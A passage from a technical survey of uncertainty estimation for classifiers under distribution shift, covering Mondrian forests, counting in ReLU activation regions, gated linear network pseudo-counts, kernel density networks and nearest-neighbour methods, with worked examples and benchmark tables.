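| 1.1 | 98.5% | 0.26 | 86% |
| 1.5 | 98.5% | 0.78 | 61% |
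| 2 | 98.5% | 0.95 | 52% |
| 1,000 | 98.5% | 1.00 | 50% |

The decline depends on the waiting times and the units of x, not on how quickly the true rate changes beyond the data. If 99% of inputs at x = 2 are positive, the ordinary tree is close to right and the Mondrian tree is badly underconfident. The uniform prior also ignores how common each class is.

Some sparse regions lie inside the boxes. In the version Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used in their experiments, a box stops splitting as soon as all its labels are the same. If the examples between 0.5 and 0.6 and between 0.9 and 1 are all positive, and there are no examples between 0.6 and 0.9, a single box can span the gap. An input at 0.75 then can't branch off. The labels also still have some influence on the leaves, because they determine when splitting stops.

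Choosing splits without the labels reduces accuracy when many measurements are irrelevant, because the program splits on them as readily as on the useful ones. On a DNA dataset with 180 attributes, Mondrian forests were less accurate than ordinary forests, and keeping only the 60 most relevant attributes significantly improved the Mondrian forests. Irrelevant measurements also add to η. An input that exceeds the box by 0.02 on each of 100 measurements has η = 2, the same as one that exceeds it by 2 on a single measurement.

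The 2014 work tested only accuracy. *Mondrian Forests for Large-Scale Regression when Uncertainty Matters* (Lakshminarayanan, Roy and Teh, 2015) extended the method to numerical labels and tested its uncertainty under distribution shift. Each input had two measurements, and some test inputs came from regions without training examples. Three kinds of forest had similar errors, but the ordinary random forest still gave low uncertainty in those regions. Extremely randomized trees, which choose thresholds partly at random, were less overconfident, but their uncertainty was erratic. The Mondrian forest's uncertainty was low where there were training data and rose smoothly elsewhere.

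A second test used flight delays. The forests were trained on the first 700,000 to 5 million flights and used to predict delays for the next 100,000. If the uncertainty estimates are right, 90% of the delays should fall inside the 90% intervals.

| Forest | Delays inside the 90% interval, 700,000 training flights | Same, 5 million training flights |
|---|---|---|
| Mondrian | 90% | 83% |
| Ordinary random forest | 83% | 80% |
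| Extremely randomized trees | 72% | 72% |

All three also made larger errors on the largest dataset. When Lakshminarayanan and colleagues shuffled its flights, so that training and test flights came from the same period, the typical error fell from 38–40 to 31–34, which suggests that the data had changed over time. The Mondrian forest's lead had shrunk to three percentage points. If the relation between a flight's attributes and its delay had changed, later flights could lie inside the boxes, where distance can't be used to detect the change. The comparison also favours the Mondrian forest somewhat, because its intervals included a term for noise in the delays, while the other forests' intervals came only from disagreement between trees.

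The more recent *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) keeps ordinary leaves but fits a Gaussian process in each one. This is a model whose predictions depend on the distance to the leaf's own examples. Far from those examples, the prediction returns to a prior mean and the uncertainty rises to its prior level.

### Separating missing knowledge from label noise

A forest can predict 50% because the labels are mixed or because its trees give different predictions. Shaker and Hüllermeier (2020), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Random Forests*, separate the two cases using entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for a 50:50 prediction between two classes and 0 for a certain one. They compute the class frequencies in each tree's leaf with Laplace's rule. The entropy of the forest's average prediction measures the total uncertainty, and the average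 entropy of the individual trees' predictions measures the label noise. The difference is the epistemic uncertainty, which reflects how much the trees differ.

If every tree gives 50%, the total uncertainty is 1 bit and all of it counts as noise. If half of the trees give 98.5% and the other half 1.5%, the average is still 50% and the total is still 1 bit, but each tree's entropy is only 0.11 bits, so the epistemic part is the remaining 0.89 bits.

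This method can count uncertainty from missing data as noise. If an input falls in a leaf with one positive and one negative example in every tree, every tree predicts 50%, so the epistemic part of the uncertainty is zero.

Shaker and Hüllermeier's alternative uses the counts themselves. For each possible rate θ of positives in a leaf, it divides the probability of the leaf's labels under θ by the highest value that any θ achieves. The result is the plausibility of θ, between 0 and 1. The support for each class is then

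support for positive = largest value, over all θ, of min(plausibility of θ, 2θ − 1)

support for negative = largest value, over all θ, of min(plausibility of θ, 1 − 2θ)

A class has high support only if some plausible rate strongly favours it. The epistemic uncertainty is the smaller of the two supports, so it is high when the data are compatible with either class. The noise is 1 minus the larger support. The forest averages the epistemic uncertainty and the noise over its trees. The table applies both methods to an input whose leaf has the same counts in every tree.

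| Positives / negatives in the leaf | Entropy: epistemic | Entropy: noise | Plausibility: epistemic | Plausibility: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 / 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 100 / 100 | 0 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| 198 / 2 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

Plausibility accounts for small counts, but neither method uses the input's position within the leaf. In the one-variable tree, the last row applies to both x = 0.6 and x = 1,000, so both get an epistemic uncertainty of practically zero. Forests that predict numbers have the same problem. *mlr3mbo* (2026), a software package for optimisation, adds the average variance within the leaves to the variance of the leaf means across trees, and neither term changes beyond the outermost thresholds.

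Shaker and Hüllermeier tested their measures by rejecting the most uncertain predictions of a 50-tree forest, and accuracy on the remaining predictions rose as they rejected more. Rejecting by epistemic uncertainty worked about as well as rejecting by aleatoric uncertainty (noise), and a neural network gave similar results. Since both measures identify predictions that are likely to be wrong, the test can't show whether they separate the two kinds of uncertainty correctly. The test also involved no distribution shift, because the test examples were a random 30% of each dataset.

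### Forest uncertainty on unfamiliar materials

In *When Active Learning Fails*, Dale, Li and colleagues (2025) removed every compound containing one element, either iron or fluorine, from a large database of materials, then trained random forests of 100 trees, boosted trees and neural networks on the rest. Removing fluorine produced a much larger shift than removing iron. When a neural network predicted formation energy, the energy released or absorbed when a compound forms, its average error was about 0.04 eV per atom on familiar materials, 0.06 on compounds with iron and 1.09 on compounds with fluorine.

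They then added compounds with the missing element back to the training data, choosing either those on which the models disagreed most or random ones. If disagreement showed where the models lacked knowledge, choosing by disagreement should have reduced the error faster. For formation energy, random choice did as well or better with both kinds of tree model and both elements. For the band gap, an electronic property, choosing by disagreement did better for iron once they had added 20% of the available compounds.

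This test is indirect because the most uncertain compounds may resemble one another, so training on them may improve the model little even if their uncertainties are correct. Dale and colleagues also tried to correct the uncertainties using familiar test materials. The corrections only sometimes improved calibration on unfamiliar materials, and in some cases made it worse.

Some researchers therefore add a separate check on whether an input resembles the training data. *Accelerated Discovery of Materials with Extreme Work Functions through Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Fidelity Screening* (2026) calibrates a random forest's uncertainty and estimates how densely training examples lie around each new material. It flags materials in sparse regions, where forest predictions often have large errors, poorly calibrated uncertainty or both.

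## Counting in the regions of a neural network

Neural networks with ReLU units also divide the input space into cells. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. For a given input, a unit is on if its output is positive and off if its output is zero. The list of these states for all units is the input's activation pattern, and all inputs with the same pattern form one cell, called an activation region.

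Within a region, the network computes a single linear function, because the units that are on output plain weighted sums and the units that are off contribute nothing. For example, a network with one input x and two units might compute the score 2 max(0, x) − 3 max(0, x − 1):

| Region | First unit | Second unit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| x below 0 | off | off | 0 |
| x from 0 to 1 | on | off | 2x |
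| x above 1 | on | on | 3 − x |

Training changes the weights, which moves the boundaries at 0 and 1, so the labels shape these regions as they shape the leaves of an ordinary tree. The outermost regions, like a tree's outermost leaves, have no outer boundary. A tree's confidence stays constant there, but a network's score keeps changing with x, so its confidence can even rise.

The number of regions grows quickly with the number of inputs and units. One layer of 100 units can divide a space with two inputs into 5,051 regions, and a space with ten inputs into about 19 trillion. A deep network for images has thousands of inputs and many layers, so it can have far more regions.

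### Why raw counts fail

In *Neural networks behave as hash encoders*, He, Lei and colleagues (2021) measured how often training examples share a region. Their redundancy ratio is (n − m)/n for n examples that occupy m regions, so it is 0.01 if 1,000 examples occupy 990 regions. They trained several kinds of network on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). Except in very narrow networks, the ratio was close to zero, so almost every training image had a region to itself.

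Ji and colleagues found that new images rarely land in regions that contain training examples. The count is then zero for both an ordinary photograph of a cat and random noise. A count of one wouldn't help much either, because with δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's margin for one example is 1.36, and an error rate can't exceed 1.

The regions also differ greatly in size. When He and colleagues fed random inputs to small networks trained on MNIST, the redundancy ratio rose above 0.8, so 1,000 random inputs would occupy fewer than 200 regions. They also found that regions containing real digits tended to be shorter along random directions than those containing random inputs. They suggest that training shrinks the regions near the data and hardly changes those far away. If so, one example in a small region near the data indicates a much higher density than one in a large region far from it, even though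 both regions have a count of one.

The patterns still carry information about the classes. He and colleagues classified MNIST images by comparing only their on-off patterns with those of training images, and reached 98.6% to 99.5% accuracy for five image networks. Images with similar patterns therefore tend to share a label, at least for familiar digits, which is a reason to pool counts from regions with similar patterns.

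### Smoothing counts over similar patterns

Ji and colleagues measure similarity by the Hamming distance H, the number of units whose on-off state differs between two patterns. They give each pair of regions i and j a weight

k(i, j) = exp(−H² / (2ρ²))

The weight is 1 for identical patterns and falls towards zero as they differ in more units, at a speed that depends on ρ. If N_j training examples lie in region j, the density of region i is

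density(i) = Σ_j N_j k(i, j) / Σ_l Σ_j N_j k(l, j)

The numerator is a pseudo-count that includes examples from similar regions. Dividing by the total over all regions makes the densities add up to 1. Every region now has a positive density, even if its own count is zero.

They smooth the network's errors in the same way, so mistakes on training examples with similar patterns contribute most to a region's estimated error rate. For N training examples in total, their bound holds with probability above 1 − δ:

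expected smoothed error(i) ≤ observed smoothed error(i) + (1 / density(i)) × √( ln(2/δ) / (2N) )

The last term replaces Hoeffding's margin. It is finite in empty regions and doubles when the density halves.

In a small example, a network has three units and all eight patterns are possible. All 10,000 training examples have the pattern "on, on, on". Here ρ = 1 and δ = 0.05.

| Units that differ from the training pattern | Raw count | Density | Uncertainty term |
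|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.309 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.187 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.042 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.003 | 3.96 |

Raw counts give the last three rows the same value, while smoothing puts them in order. The value of 3.96 is useless as a limit on an error rate, but it can still help rank inputs.

The bound applies to the smoothed error, which mixes in errors from other regions, and not to the region's own error rate. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the two generally differ even with unlimited data in the region. The proof also assumes that the network was fixed before the examples were drawn, but the network was trained on those examples, so its error on them is likely to be lower than on new inputs. Ji and colleagues chose ρ and δ by how well the resulting score separated right from wrong answers on validation images, so δ is a tuning parameter and no longer the probability that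 the bound fails.

### Tests on CIFAR and SVHN

For large networks, Ji and colleagues used only the pattern of the last ReLU layer. They included every conceivable pattern in the density's denominator, because it is infeasible to list only those that occur. They tested two standard image networks, VGG16 and ResNet50. The unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-100, which has photographs in 100 other classes, and SVHN, which has street photographs of house numbers. They used no unfamiliar images to tune the method.

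The table shows the AUROC of each score for a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10. The first two columns show how well the score separates familiar from unfamiliar images, and the last shows how well it separates right from wrong answers on familiar images. Entropy is computed from the softmax probabilities, and cluster distance is the distance to the nearest cluster of training images in feature space.

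| Score | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | Right or wrong on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed region bound | 0.862 | 0.915 | 0.889 |
| Largest softmax probability | 0.827 | 0.858 | 0.895 |
| Entropy | 0.822 | 0.858 | 0.890 |
| Cluster distance | 0.867 | 0.892 | 0.867 |

Smoothed counts were clearly better than softmax scores at detecting unfamiliar images, but not at detecting the network's mistakes on familiar ones. Cluster distance, which doesn't use regions, did slightly better on CIFAR-100. Averaged over both tasks and all networks and datasets, the bound fell 0.007 short of the best method in each setting, and entropy 0.014 short. The bound's advantage over entropy is small, and Ji and colleagues note that entropy is simpler and takes less computation.

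All these results measure ranking, so they don't show how often the network is right at a given score, and the score isn't a probability.

Some unfamiliar images also fell in dense regions. Ji and colleagues ranked the CIFAR-100 classes by their typical scores and found that those resembling the CIFAR-10 classes, mainly mammals and vehicles, were rated the most reliable. A network trained on CIFAR-10 has no correct label for most of them, so their high density reflects resemblance to the training classes and doesn't indicate that the predicted label is correct.

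### Similar patterns can lie far apart

Smoothing by Hamming distance assumes that patterns become less alike as inputs move apart. In a network with several layers, the opposite can happen. Suppose the first layer has one unit that is on for x above 0 and one that is on for x below 0, and the second layer has three units that are on when |x| exceeds 1. Writing 1 for on and 0 for off, we can compare every pattern with the one at x = −2:

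| x | First layer | Second layer | Hamming distance from x = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 2 |

If all the training examples lie near −2, smoothing gives the input at 2 a higher density than the input at −0.5, even though −0.5 is much closer to those examples. This helps if x and −x have the same label, because the network then pools relevant evidence. Otherwise, the smoothed count includes examples from the wrong side of zero.

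Lewandowski, Eghbalzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *On Space Folds of ReLU Neural Networks*, call this effect folding and prove that it requires at least two hidden layers. They drew straight lines between MNIST images of different digits and looked for places where the Hamming distance from the starting image fell along the line. They found folding on 35% to 44% of the lines in networks with 60 units, and on 97% to 99% in networks with 600 units. *The Space Between* (2025) illustrates the related case in which two regions are closer to each other in Hamming distance than either is to a region between them.

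These studies show that distance between patterns is not a reliable substitute for distance between inputs, particularly in larger networks. They don't measure how often folding produces a misleading density, and they use the patterns of all hidden layers, while Ji and colleagues used only those of the last layer.

### Hash codes and half-space counters

Another way to get useful counts is to draw the boundaries at random before training. SimHash, a method for finding similar items quickly, draws random flat boundaries through the origin and gives each input a code that records which side of each boundary it falls on. Inputs that point in similar directions tend to share a code, so a program can count how many earlier inputs had the same code. Researchers have used these counts to help programs explore video games, by rewarding the programs for reaching situations with rarely seen codes.

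Choosing the number of boundaries involves the same trade-off as choosing the size of a cell. Ten boundaries allow at most 1,024 codes, so each code covers many different inputs. Fifty allow up to about 10^15, so most codes have a count of zero. A SimHash code also does not depend on an input's distance from the origin. Multiplying every measurement by 1,000 moves the input far away but leaves it on the same side of every boundary through the origin.

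Sezener, Hutter and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Contextual Bandits using Gated Linear Networks*, describe a method that does not need a complete match. Each unit in a gated linear network has its own random boundary, which stays fixed during training and divides the input space into two half-spaces. For each unit, the program keeps a separate set of weights for each side of the boundary and counts the training examples that fall on that side.

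A new input lies on one side of each unit's boundary, so it has one count N_u per unit. Sezener and colleagues combine these counts with a soft minimum, a weighted average in which small counts get most of the weight:

pseudo-count = Σ_u w_u N_u / Σ_u w_u, where w_u = exp(−ln(t) × N_u / N_max)

Here t is the number of steps so far and N_max is the largest of the counts. Suppose three units have counts of 100, 100 and 2 at step 1,000. The two large counts each get a weight of exp(−6.91), or 0.001, and the small one gets exp(−0.138), or 0.871. The pseudo-count is

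(0.001 × 100 + 0.001 × 100 + 0.871 × 2) / (0.001 + 0.001 + 0.871) = 1.94 / 0.873 = 2.2

An ordinary average would give 67. The minus sign in the exponent is essential, because without it the result would be 99.9, close to the maximum. The sign appears in the paper's definition but is missing from the next line.

The program uses the pseudo-count to decide what to try next. In a contextual bandit problem, it sees some information, such as a customer's profile, chooses one of several actions and learns the reward for that action only. Sezener and colleagues keep separate counters for each action and add a bonus to its predicted reward:

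bonus = C × √( ln(t) / pseudo-count )

At step 1,000 the bonus is 1.76C for a pseudo-count of 2.2 and 0.26C for a pseudo-count of 100, where C is a constant that the developers set. The program picks the action with the highest total, so it tends to try actions with little evidence behind them.

On seven bandit tasks, mostly built from public datasets, the method had the best average rank among ten algorithms, 2.29 against 3.00 for the runner-up. It came first on three tasks and never ranked below fifth. It was the only algorithm that used each example once without storing it. Sezener and colleagues tuned their own method, but used the published settings for the others after finding that further tuning made little difference.

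These ranks measure how much reward the whole system collected. They don't separate the contribution of the pseudo-count from that of the network's predictions, or show whether any stated probability was calibrated. Each task also drew its inputs from one dataset or simulator throughout, so none involved a planned distribution shift.

*Gaussian Gated Linear Networks* (Budden, Marblestone and colleagues, 2020) extended the approach to rewards that can take any value. On three tasks, the extended version again had the best average rank, 2.00 against 2.67 for the next method, but it came first on only one of them.

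### When half-space counts are too high

An input far from the training data can share every half-space with training examples. Suppose 1,000 training examples lie evenly between 0 and 1, and three units have boundaries at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. An input at 0.9 is above all three boundaries, so its counts are 800, 500 and 200, and its pseudo-count at step 1,000 is 224. An input at 1,000 is also above all three, so it has the same pseudo-count.

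Random boundaries have one advantage over the thresholds of a tree, which always lie between training values, because they can fall beyond the training data. If a fourth unit has its boundary at 1.5, above every training example, the input at 1,000 has a fourth count of zero and its pseudo-count falls to 36. Whether the method detects a distant input therefore depends on where the random boundaries fall. Beyond the last boundary, the pseudo-count no longer changes with distance. Sezener and colleagues assume that every measurement lies between 0 and 1, which rules out an input at 1,000 but still allows regions without training examples inside that range.

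The counts can also be too high in such a region. Suppose half of 1,000 examples have low temperature and high blood pressure, and the other half have the reverse. One boundary separates low from high temperature, and another does the same for blood pressure. A patient with high values of both has two counts of 500 and a pseudo-count of 500, although nobody in the training data had that combination. More boundaries at other angles can separate this empty corner from the data and lower the pseudo-count. The convergence proofs by Sezener and colleagues apply only to combinations of sides that have positive probability, so they give no guarantee in the empty corner.

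More recent work has applied counting to offline reinforcement learning, where a program learns to act from a fixed set of records. Here a low count leads to a penalty instead of a bonus, because the program can't test unfamiliar actions. Shen and Huang (2024), in *Grid-Mapping Pseudo-Count Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, divide each measurement into intervals and count visits to each cell of the resulting grid. They penalise an action in proportion to √(ln(T)/n), where n is its cell's pseudo-count and T measures training time. Their formula maps inputs to cells by taking a remainder, as a 12-hour clock shows 13:00 as 1. A value outside the range of the data can therefore fall in a cell that already has a high count. They include an adjustable factor to reduce such mistakes.

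### Replacing each region's function with a Gaussian

Half-space counters and smoothed counts ignore an input's position within its region. The kernel method of Dey and colleagues, which they apply to both forests and ReLU networks, takes account of it. They call the two versions kernel density forests and kernel density networks. Starting from a trained model, the program proceeds as follows:

1. It finds every region that contains training examples and ignores the empty ones.
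2. It fits a Gaussian to the examples in each of these regions, using their mean and their variance along each measurement.
3. For a new input, it finds the most similar of these regions. In a forest, similarity is the share of trees in which two inputs fall in the same leaf. In a network, it is the share of paths from the first layer to the last on which all units have the same on-off states.
4. It computes a density for each class from that region's Gaussian and class counts, adds a small constant, and converts the densities into probabilities with Bayes' rule.

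If region r contains n_ry of the n_y training examples of class y, and G_r(x) is the height of its Gaussian at input x, the density for class y is

density of y at x = (n_ry / n_y) × G_r(x) + b / log n

Here n is the total number of training examples and b is a setting. Bayes' rule multiplies this density by the class prior, the share n_y / n of training examples that belong to class y, and divides by the total over all classes. After some cancelling, we get a familiar formula:

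confidence in y = (n_ry + m × prior of y) / (n_r + m), where m = (b / log n) × n / G_r(x)

This is the smoothing rule for counts, with m imaginary examples divided among the classes according to their priors. In ordinary smoothing m is fixed, but here it grows as the input moves away from the centre of the region and the Gaussian falls. The formula leaves out a refinement in which similar regions share some of their examples.

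In this example, a region has 98 positives and 2 negatives, the two classes are equally common, and the settings make m equal to 0.01 at the centre. The distance is in standard deviations of the Gaussian.

| Distance from the centre | Imaginary examples m | Confidence in "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 98% |
| 3 | 0.9 | 98% |
| 4 | 30 | 87% |
| 5 | 2,700 | 52% |
| 6 | 660,000 | 50% |

The confidence barely changes up to three standard deviations, then collapses between three and five. Without the constant b / log n, m would be zero and the confidence would stay at 98% at any distance, because the Gaussian appears in the density of every class and cancels out.

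The Gaussian's width therefore matters a great deal, but in a neural network there may be little data to estimate it. Dey and colleagues found that as they made their networks wider, the number of occupied regions approached the number of training examples, much as He and colleagues had reported. A region with a single example has no variance to measure, so under the published formula the Gaussian's width there depends only on a small constant that the developers add to every variance.

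### Accuracy and calibration of the kernel method

Dey and colleagues tested the kernel network on images by attaching it to the last layers of a vision transformer, another type of image network. The regions and Gaussians lie in the feature space that the earlier layers compute. On familiar images, the method slightly reduced accuracy, while calibration was equal or better. Accuracy fell from 98.06% to 97.45% on CIFAR-10 and from 86.72% to 85.46% on CIFAR-100. The ECE fell from 0.01 to practically zero on CIFAR-10 and from 0.10 to 0.02 on CIFAR-100.

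For unfamiliar images, they defined a measure called the OOD calibration error (OCE). For each image, it takes the difference between the model's highest class probability and the highest class prior, ignoring the sign, and then averages these differences:

OCE = average of |highest probability − highest prior|

With ten equally common classes, the highest prior is 0.1. The highest of ten probabilities can't be lower than 0.1, so the mean confidence is the OCE plus 0.1. The table shows both for the model trained on CIFAR-10.

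| Unfamiliar images | OCE, original | OCE, kernel network | Mean confidence, original | Mean confidence, kernel network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.87 | 0.01 | 97% | 11% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 57% | 22% |
| Random noise | 0.28 | 0.03 | 38% | 13% |

The original model was more confident about house numbers (SVHN) than about noise, and the kernel network removed nearly all of that confidence. It left some confidence on the CIFAR-100 photographs, which are more like the training images. An alternative called outlier exposure, unlike the kernel network, needs examples of unfamiliar images for training. It reached 0.04 on SVHN but only 0.29 on CIFAR-100.

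A model can score well on AUROC and poorly on OCE. Isotonic regression, a standard method that recalibrates a model's scores on familiar data, separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 images with an AUROC of 0.96, slightly above the kernel network's 0.95. But its OCE on CIFAR-100 was 0.47, no better than the original model's.

### What the OOD calibration error assumes

The OCE uses the class prior as the right confidence for every unfamiliar input, regardless of whether the model's answers are correct. This is another convention when the inputs have no valid label, such as house numbers shown to a model of animals and vehicles. But when unfamiliar inputs do have a valid label, the OCE can penalise a model whose confidence matches its accuracy. The classifier that labels 90% of cartoon cats and dogs correctly would have an OCE of 0.4 if it stated 90% confidence, and a perfect score of zero if it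 stated 50%.

This problem arises in a simulation by Dey and colleagues, who trained a network to distinguish circles from rectangles, all drawn at the same brightness, and then changed the brightness of the test images. The kernel network's confidence fell as the brightness moved away from its training value, while the original network stayed confident. Dey and colleagues call the original network overconfident, but changing a shape's brightness doesn't change its correct label. Whether the network's confidence was too high depends on how many dim shapes it classified correctly, which can't be determined from a plot of confidence alone.

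Dey and colleagues prove that the kernel method's confidence converges to the class priors as the distance to the nearest training example goes to infinity. They give no guarantee at any finite distance, and argue that none could hold for every training distribution. For images, this distance is measured in feature space, where the Gaussians are. Pixel values have a fixed range, so no image is infinitely far from the training images, and an image with very different pixels may still have features close to theirs. The evidence that the method works on real images therefore comes from the experiments, not the proof.

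### Boxes around groups of regions

A more recent method puts a hard limit around the data instead of a Gaussian. In *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) group the training examples of each class by the similarity of their activation patterns. For image networks, they compare the share of positions at which each feature detector is on, so that an object's position in the image matters less. They then record the lowest and highest values of many internal measurements for each group, such as a detector's strongest response. These ranges form a box, much like those in a Mondrian tree.

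The basic score for a new image is the number of internal measurements that fall outside the best-fitting box of the predicted class, so an image that fits a box completely scores zero. Each box is closed in the space of internal measurements, so the method does not treat an entire open region as familiar.

The tests used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in two settings. The "far" images included digits, textures and scenery, and the "near" images were photographs of objects from similar datasets. The table compares boxes that use only the features just before the final output with boxes that also use measurements from earlier layers.

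| Training data | Measurements | AUROC, far | AUROC, near |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Final features only | 0.925 | 0.900 |
| CIFAR-10 | Earlier layers as well | 0.945 | 0.907 |
| CIFAR-100 | Final features only | 0.835 | 0.796 |
| CIFAR-100 | Earlier layers as well | 0.880 | 0.775 |

Measurements from earlier layers improved detection of far images on both datasets but worsened detection of near images on CIFAR-100. Yahiaoui and colleagues explain that early layers respond to simple properties such as edges and colours, which near images share with the training data.

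The number of groups involves the same trade-off as the number of cells in a partition. On CIFAR-10, with 5,000 training images per class, smaller groups gave tighter boxes and better detection. On CIFAR-100, with 500 per class, smaller groups slightly worsened detection of near images, because the lowest and highest values in a small group depend heavily on chance.

A box also doesn't record how many training examples lie in each part of it. One unusual training image can stretch the box, and every image inside then scores zero, whether it lies among hundreds of training examples or in an empty corner near the unusual one. Like the density of Ji and colleagues, the score ranks images by familiarity and isn't a probability that the network is right.

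## Distances and votes of nearest neighbours

A partition fixes its regions first, so a region can contain any number of training examples, including none. A nearest-neighbour method instead fixes the number of examples, k. For each new input, it finds the k closest training examples, however far away they are. Its region is a ball around the input just large enough to contain them, so the count is always k, even where training data are sparse.

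The neighbours then vote, and the confidence is the share of votes for the winning class. Suppose 1,000 training examples lie evenly between 0 and 1, and all those above 0.5 are positive. With k = 10, all 10 votes are positive at both x = 0.75 and x = 1,000. The plain frequency gives 100% at both points, and Laplace's rule gives 11/12, or 92%.

### Why distance must enter separately

The size of the ball does contain information about how sparse the data are. If the ball has volume V and the density of inputs is roughly constant inside it, an input falls in the ball with a probability of about density × V. The observed share of training examples in the ball is k/n. Setting the two equal gives the nearest-neighbour density estimate:

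density at x ≈ k / (nV)

With one measurement, V is the length of an interval, which is twice the distance to the k-th neighbour.

| x | Vote | Distance to tenth neighbour | Estimated density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 10 of 10 | 0.005 | 1.0 |
| 1.1 | 10 of 10 | 0.109 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 10 of 10 | 1.009 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 10 of 10 | 999 | 0.000005 |

The vote does not depend on this density. If k_y of the k neighbours and n_y of the n training examples belong to class y, the density of that class at x is about k_y / (n_y V). Multiplying by the class's share of the training data, n_y / n, gives k_y / (nV). Dividing by the total over all classes, k / (nV), cancels the volume V and leaves the vote share, k_y / k. The Gaussian in the kernel method of Dey and colleagues would cancel in the same way without the method's added constant. A method whose confidence should fall far from the data therefore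 has to use distance in some other way.

### Rejecting distant inputs

The distance alone can serve as a novelty score. Earlier methods fitted a Gaussian to each class in feature space and measured how far an input lay from the closest one. Sun and colleagues (2022) instead used the distance to the k-th nearest training example, which requires no assumption about the shape of the classes. *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (Roschewitz and Glocker, 2023) describes the method as labelling an input OOD if this distance exceeds a threshold that 95% to 99% of training examples stay below. The threshold limits false alarms on familiar inputs, but it doesn't give the probability that an accepted or rejected answer is right.

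Roschewitz and Glocker use distance for a different purpose, which is to estimate a model's accuracy on new images without labels. They start from an existing method that counts an answer as right if its confidence exceeds a threshold. Developers set the threshold on labelled validation images from the training distribution, so that the share of answers below it equals the model's error rate there. Roschewitz and Glocker add a distance check:

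1. For each image, they compute the average distance in feature space to the 25 nearest training images.
2. For each class, they find the distance that 99% of its validation images stay below.
3. They count a new answer as right only if its confidence is high enough and its distance is below the limit for the predicted class.

If 850 of 1,000 new images pass the confidence test but 200 of those lie too far away, the estimated accuracy falls from 85% to 65%.

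They tested this on 13 classification tasks, with shifts that ranged from artificial corruption to new hospitals. The median reduction in estimation error was 30%. The table shows the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, for some of the tasks.

| Shift | Confidence only | Confidence and distance |
|---|---|---|
| Small photographs to corrupted versions (CIFAR-10) | 1.2 | 1.1 |
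| Photographs to sketches (ImageNet) | 6.1 | 3.3 |
| Handwritten digits to house numbers (MNIST to SVHN) | 49.5 | 16.0 |
| Photographs to paintings, sketches and cartoons (PACS) | 46.0 | 26.2 |
| Wildlife cameras to new locations (iCam) | 7.2 | 9.1 |

The distance check made the estimates worse for the wildlife cameras. Roschewitz and Glocker explain that some animals were missing from the validation images, so the limits were unsuitable.

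Counting every distant answer as wrong is the same as giving it a confidence of zero. Many cartoons lie far from the photographs, but the model may still classify some of them correctly. Roschewitz and Glocker acknowledge that the estimates can be much too low under shifts as large as the one in PACS. A competing method, which ignores distance and compares the model's predicted probabilities with the class frequencies in training, had an error of only 12.6 points on PACS.

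### Combining weighted votes with density

Kotelevskii, Artemenkov and colleagues, in *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network*, describe a method called NUQ, which uses both the neighbours' labels and the density around the input. Close neighbours get more weight in the vote, usually through a Gaussian that falls with distance:

probability of class c = total weight of neighbours in class c / total weight of all neighbours

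Weighting doesn't solve the problem by itself, because ten distant positives still give 100%. NUQ therefore adds an error term. For two classes, with η as the estimated probability of a positive:

label noise = min(η, 1 − η)

epistemic uncertainty = 2 × √(2/π) × √( η(1 − η) / m ), where m = N × density / C

Here N is the number of training examples and C is a constant that depends on the weighting function. The number m acts as a pseudo-count, and the last square root is the standard error of a frequency based on m examples. The factor √(2/π) converts that standard error into an average error, and the factor 2 comes from a bound on how much an error in η can raise the classifier's error rate.

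| η | Pseudo-count m | Label noise | Epistemic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Sparse data raise the uncertainty only when the neighbours disagree, because when they all agree, η(1 − η) is zero and so is the uncertainty, whatever the density. The formula therefore gives zero uncertainty to the vote of 10 out of 10 at x = 1,000. The Wald interval has the same flaw for small counts. Adding imaginary examples to the vote, as Laplace's rule does, would remove the flaw.

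Kotelevskii and colleagues derive NUQ for covariate shift, but their shift experiments measure only how well it ranks unfamiliar images above familiar ones. The table shows the AUROCs for this ranking. DDU is an alternative method that fits Gaussians in feature space.

| Training images | Unfamiliar images | Largest softmax probability | Ensemble of five networks | DDU | NUQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
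| CIFAR-100 | SVHN, house numbers | 0.797 | 0.829 | 0.896 | 0.897 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN, scenes | 0.815 | 0.865 | 0.921 | 0.923 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-O, classes absent from ImageNet | 0.282 | 0.519 | 0.741 | 0.824 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-R, artistic renditions of ImageNet classes | 0.804 | 0.844 | 0.801 | 0.995 |

On CIFAR-100, NUQ also took its density from Gaussians because that worked best, which probably explains why it barely differs from DDU. On ImageNet it used the neighbours, and its lead was large. (The paper's discussion swaps the names of the two ImageNet test sets, but its results table has them as above.)

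The AUROC of 0.995 means that almost every rendition had a higher uncertainty than almost every photograph, including any renditions that the network classified correctly. It is not evidence of calibration, because a painting of a dog has a valid label and the network may well get it right.

### Adjusting softmax confidence by distance

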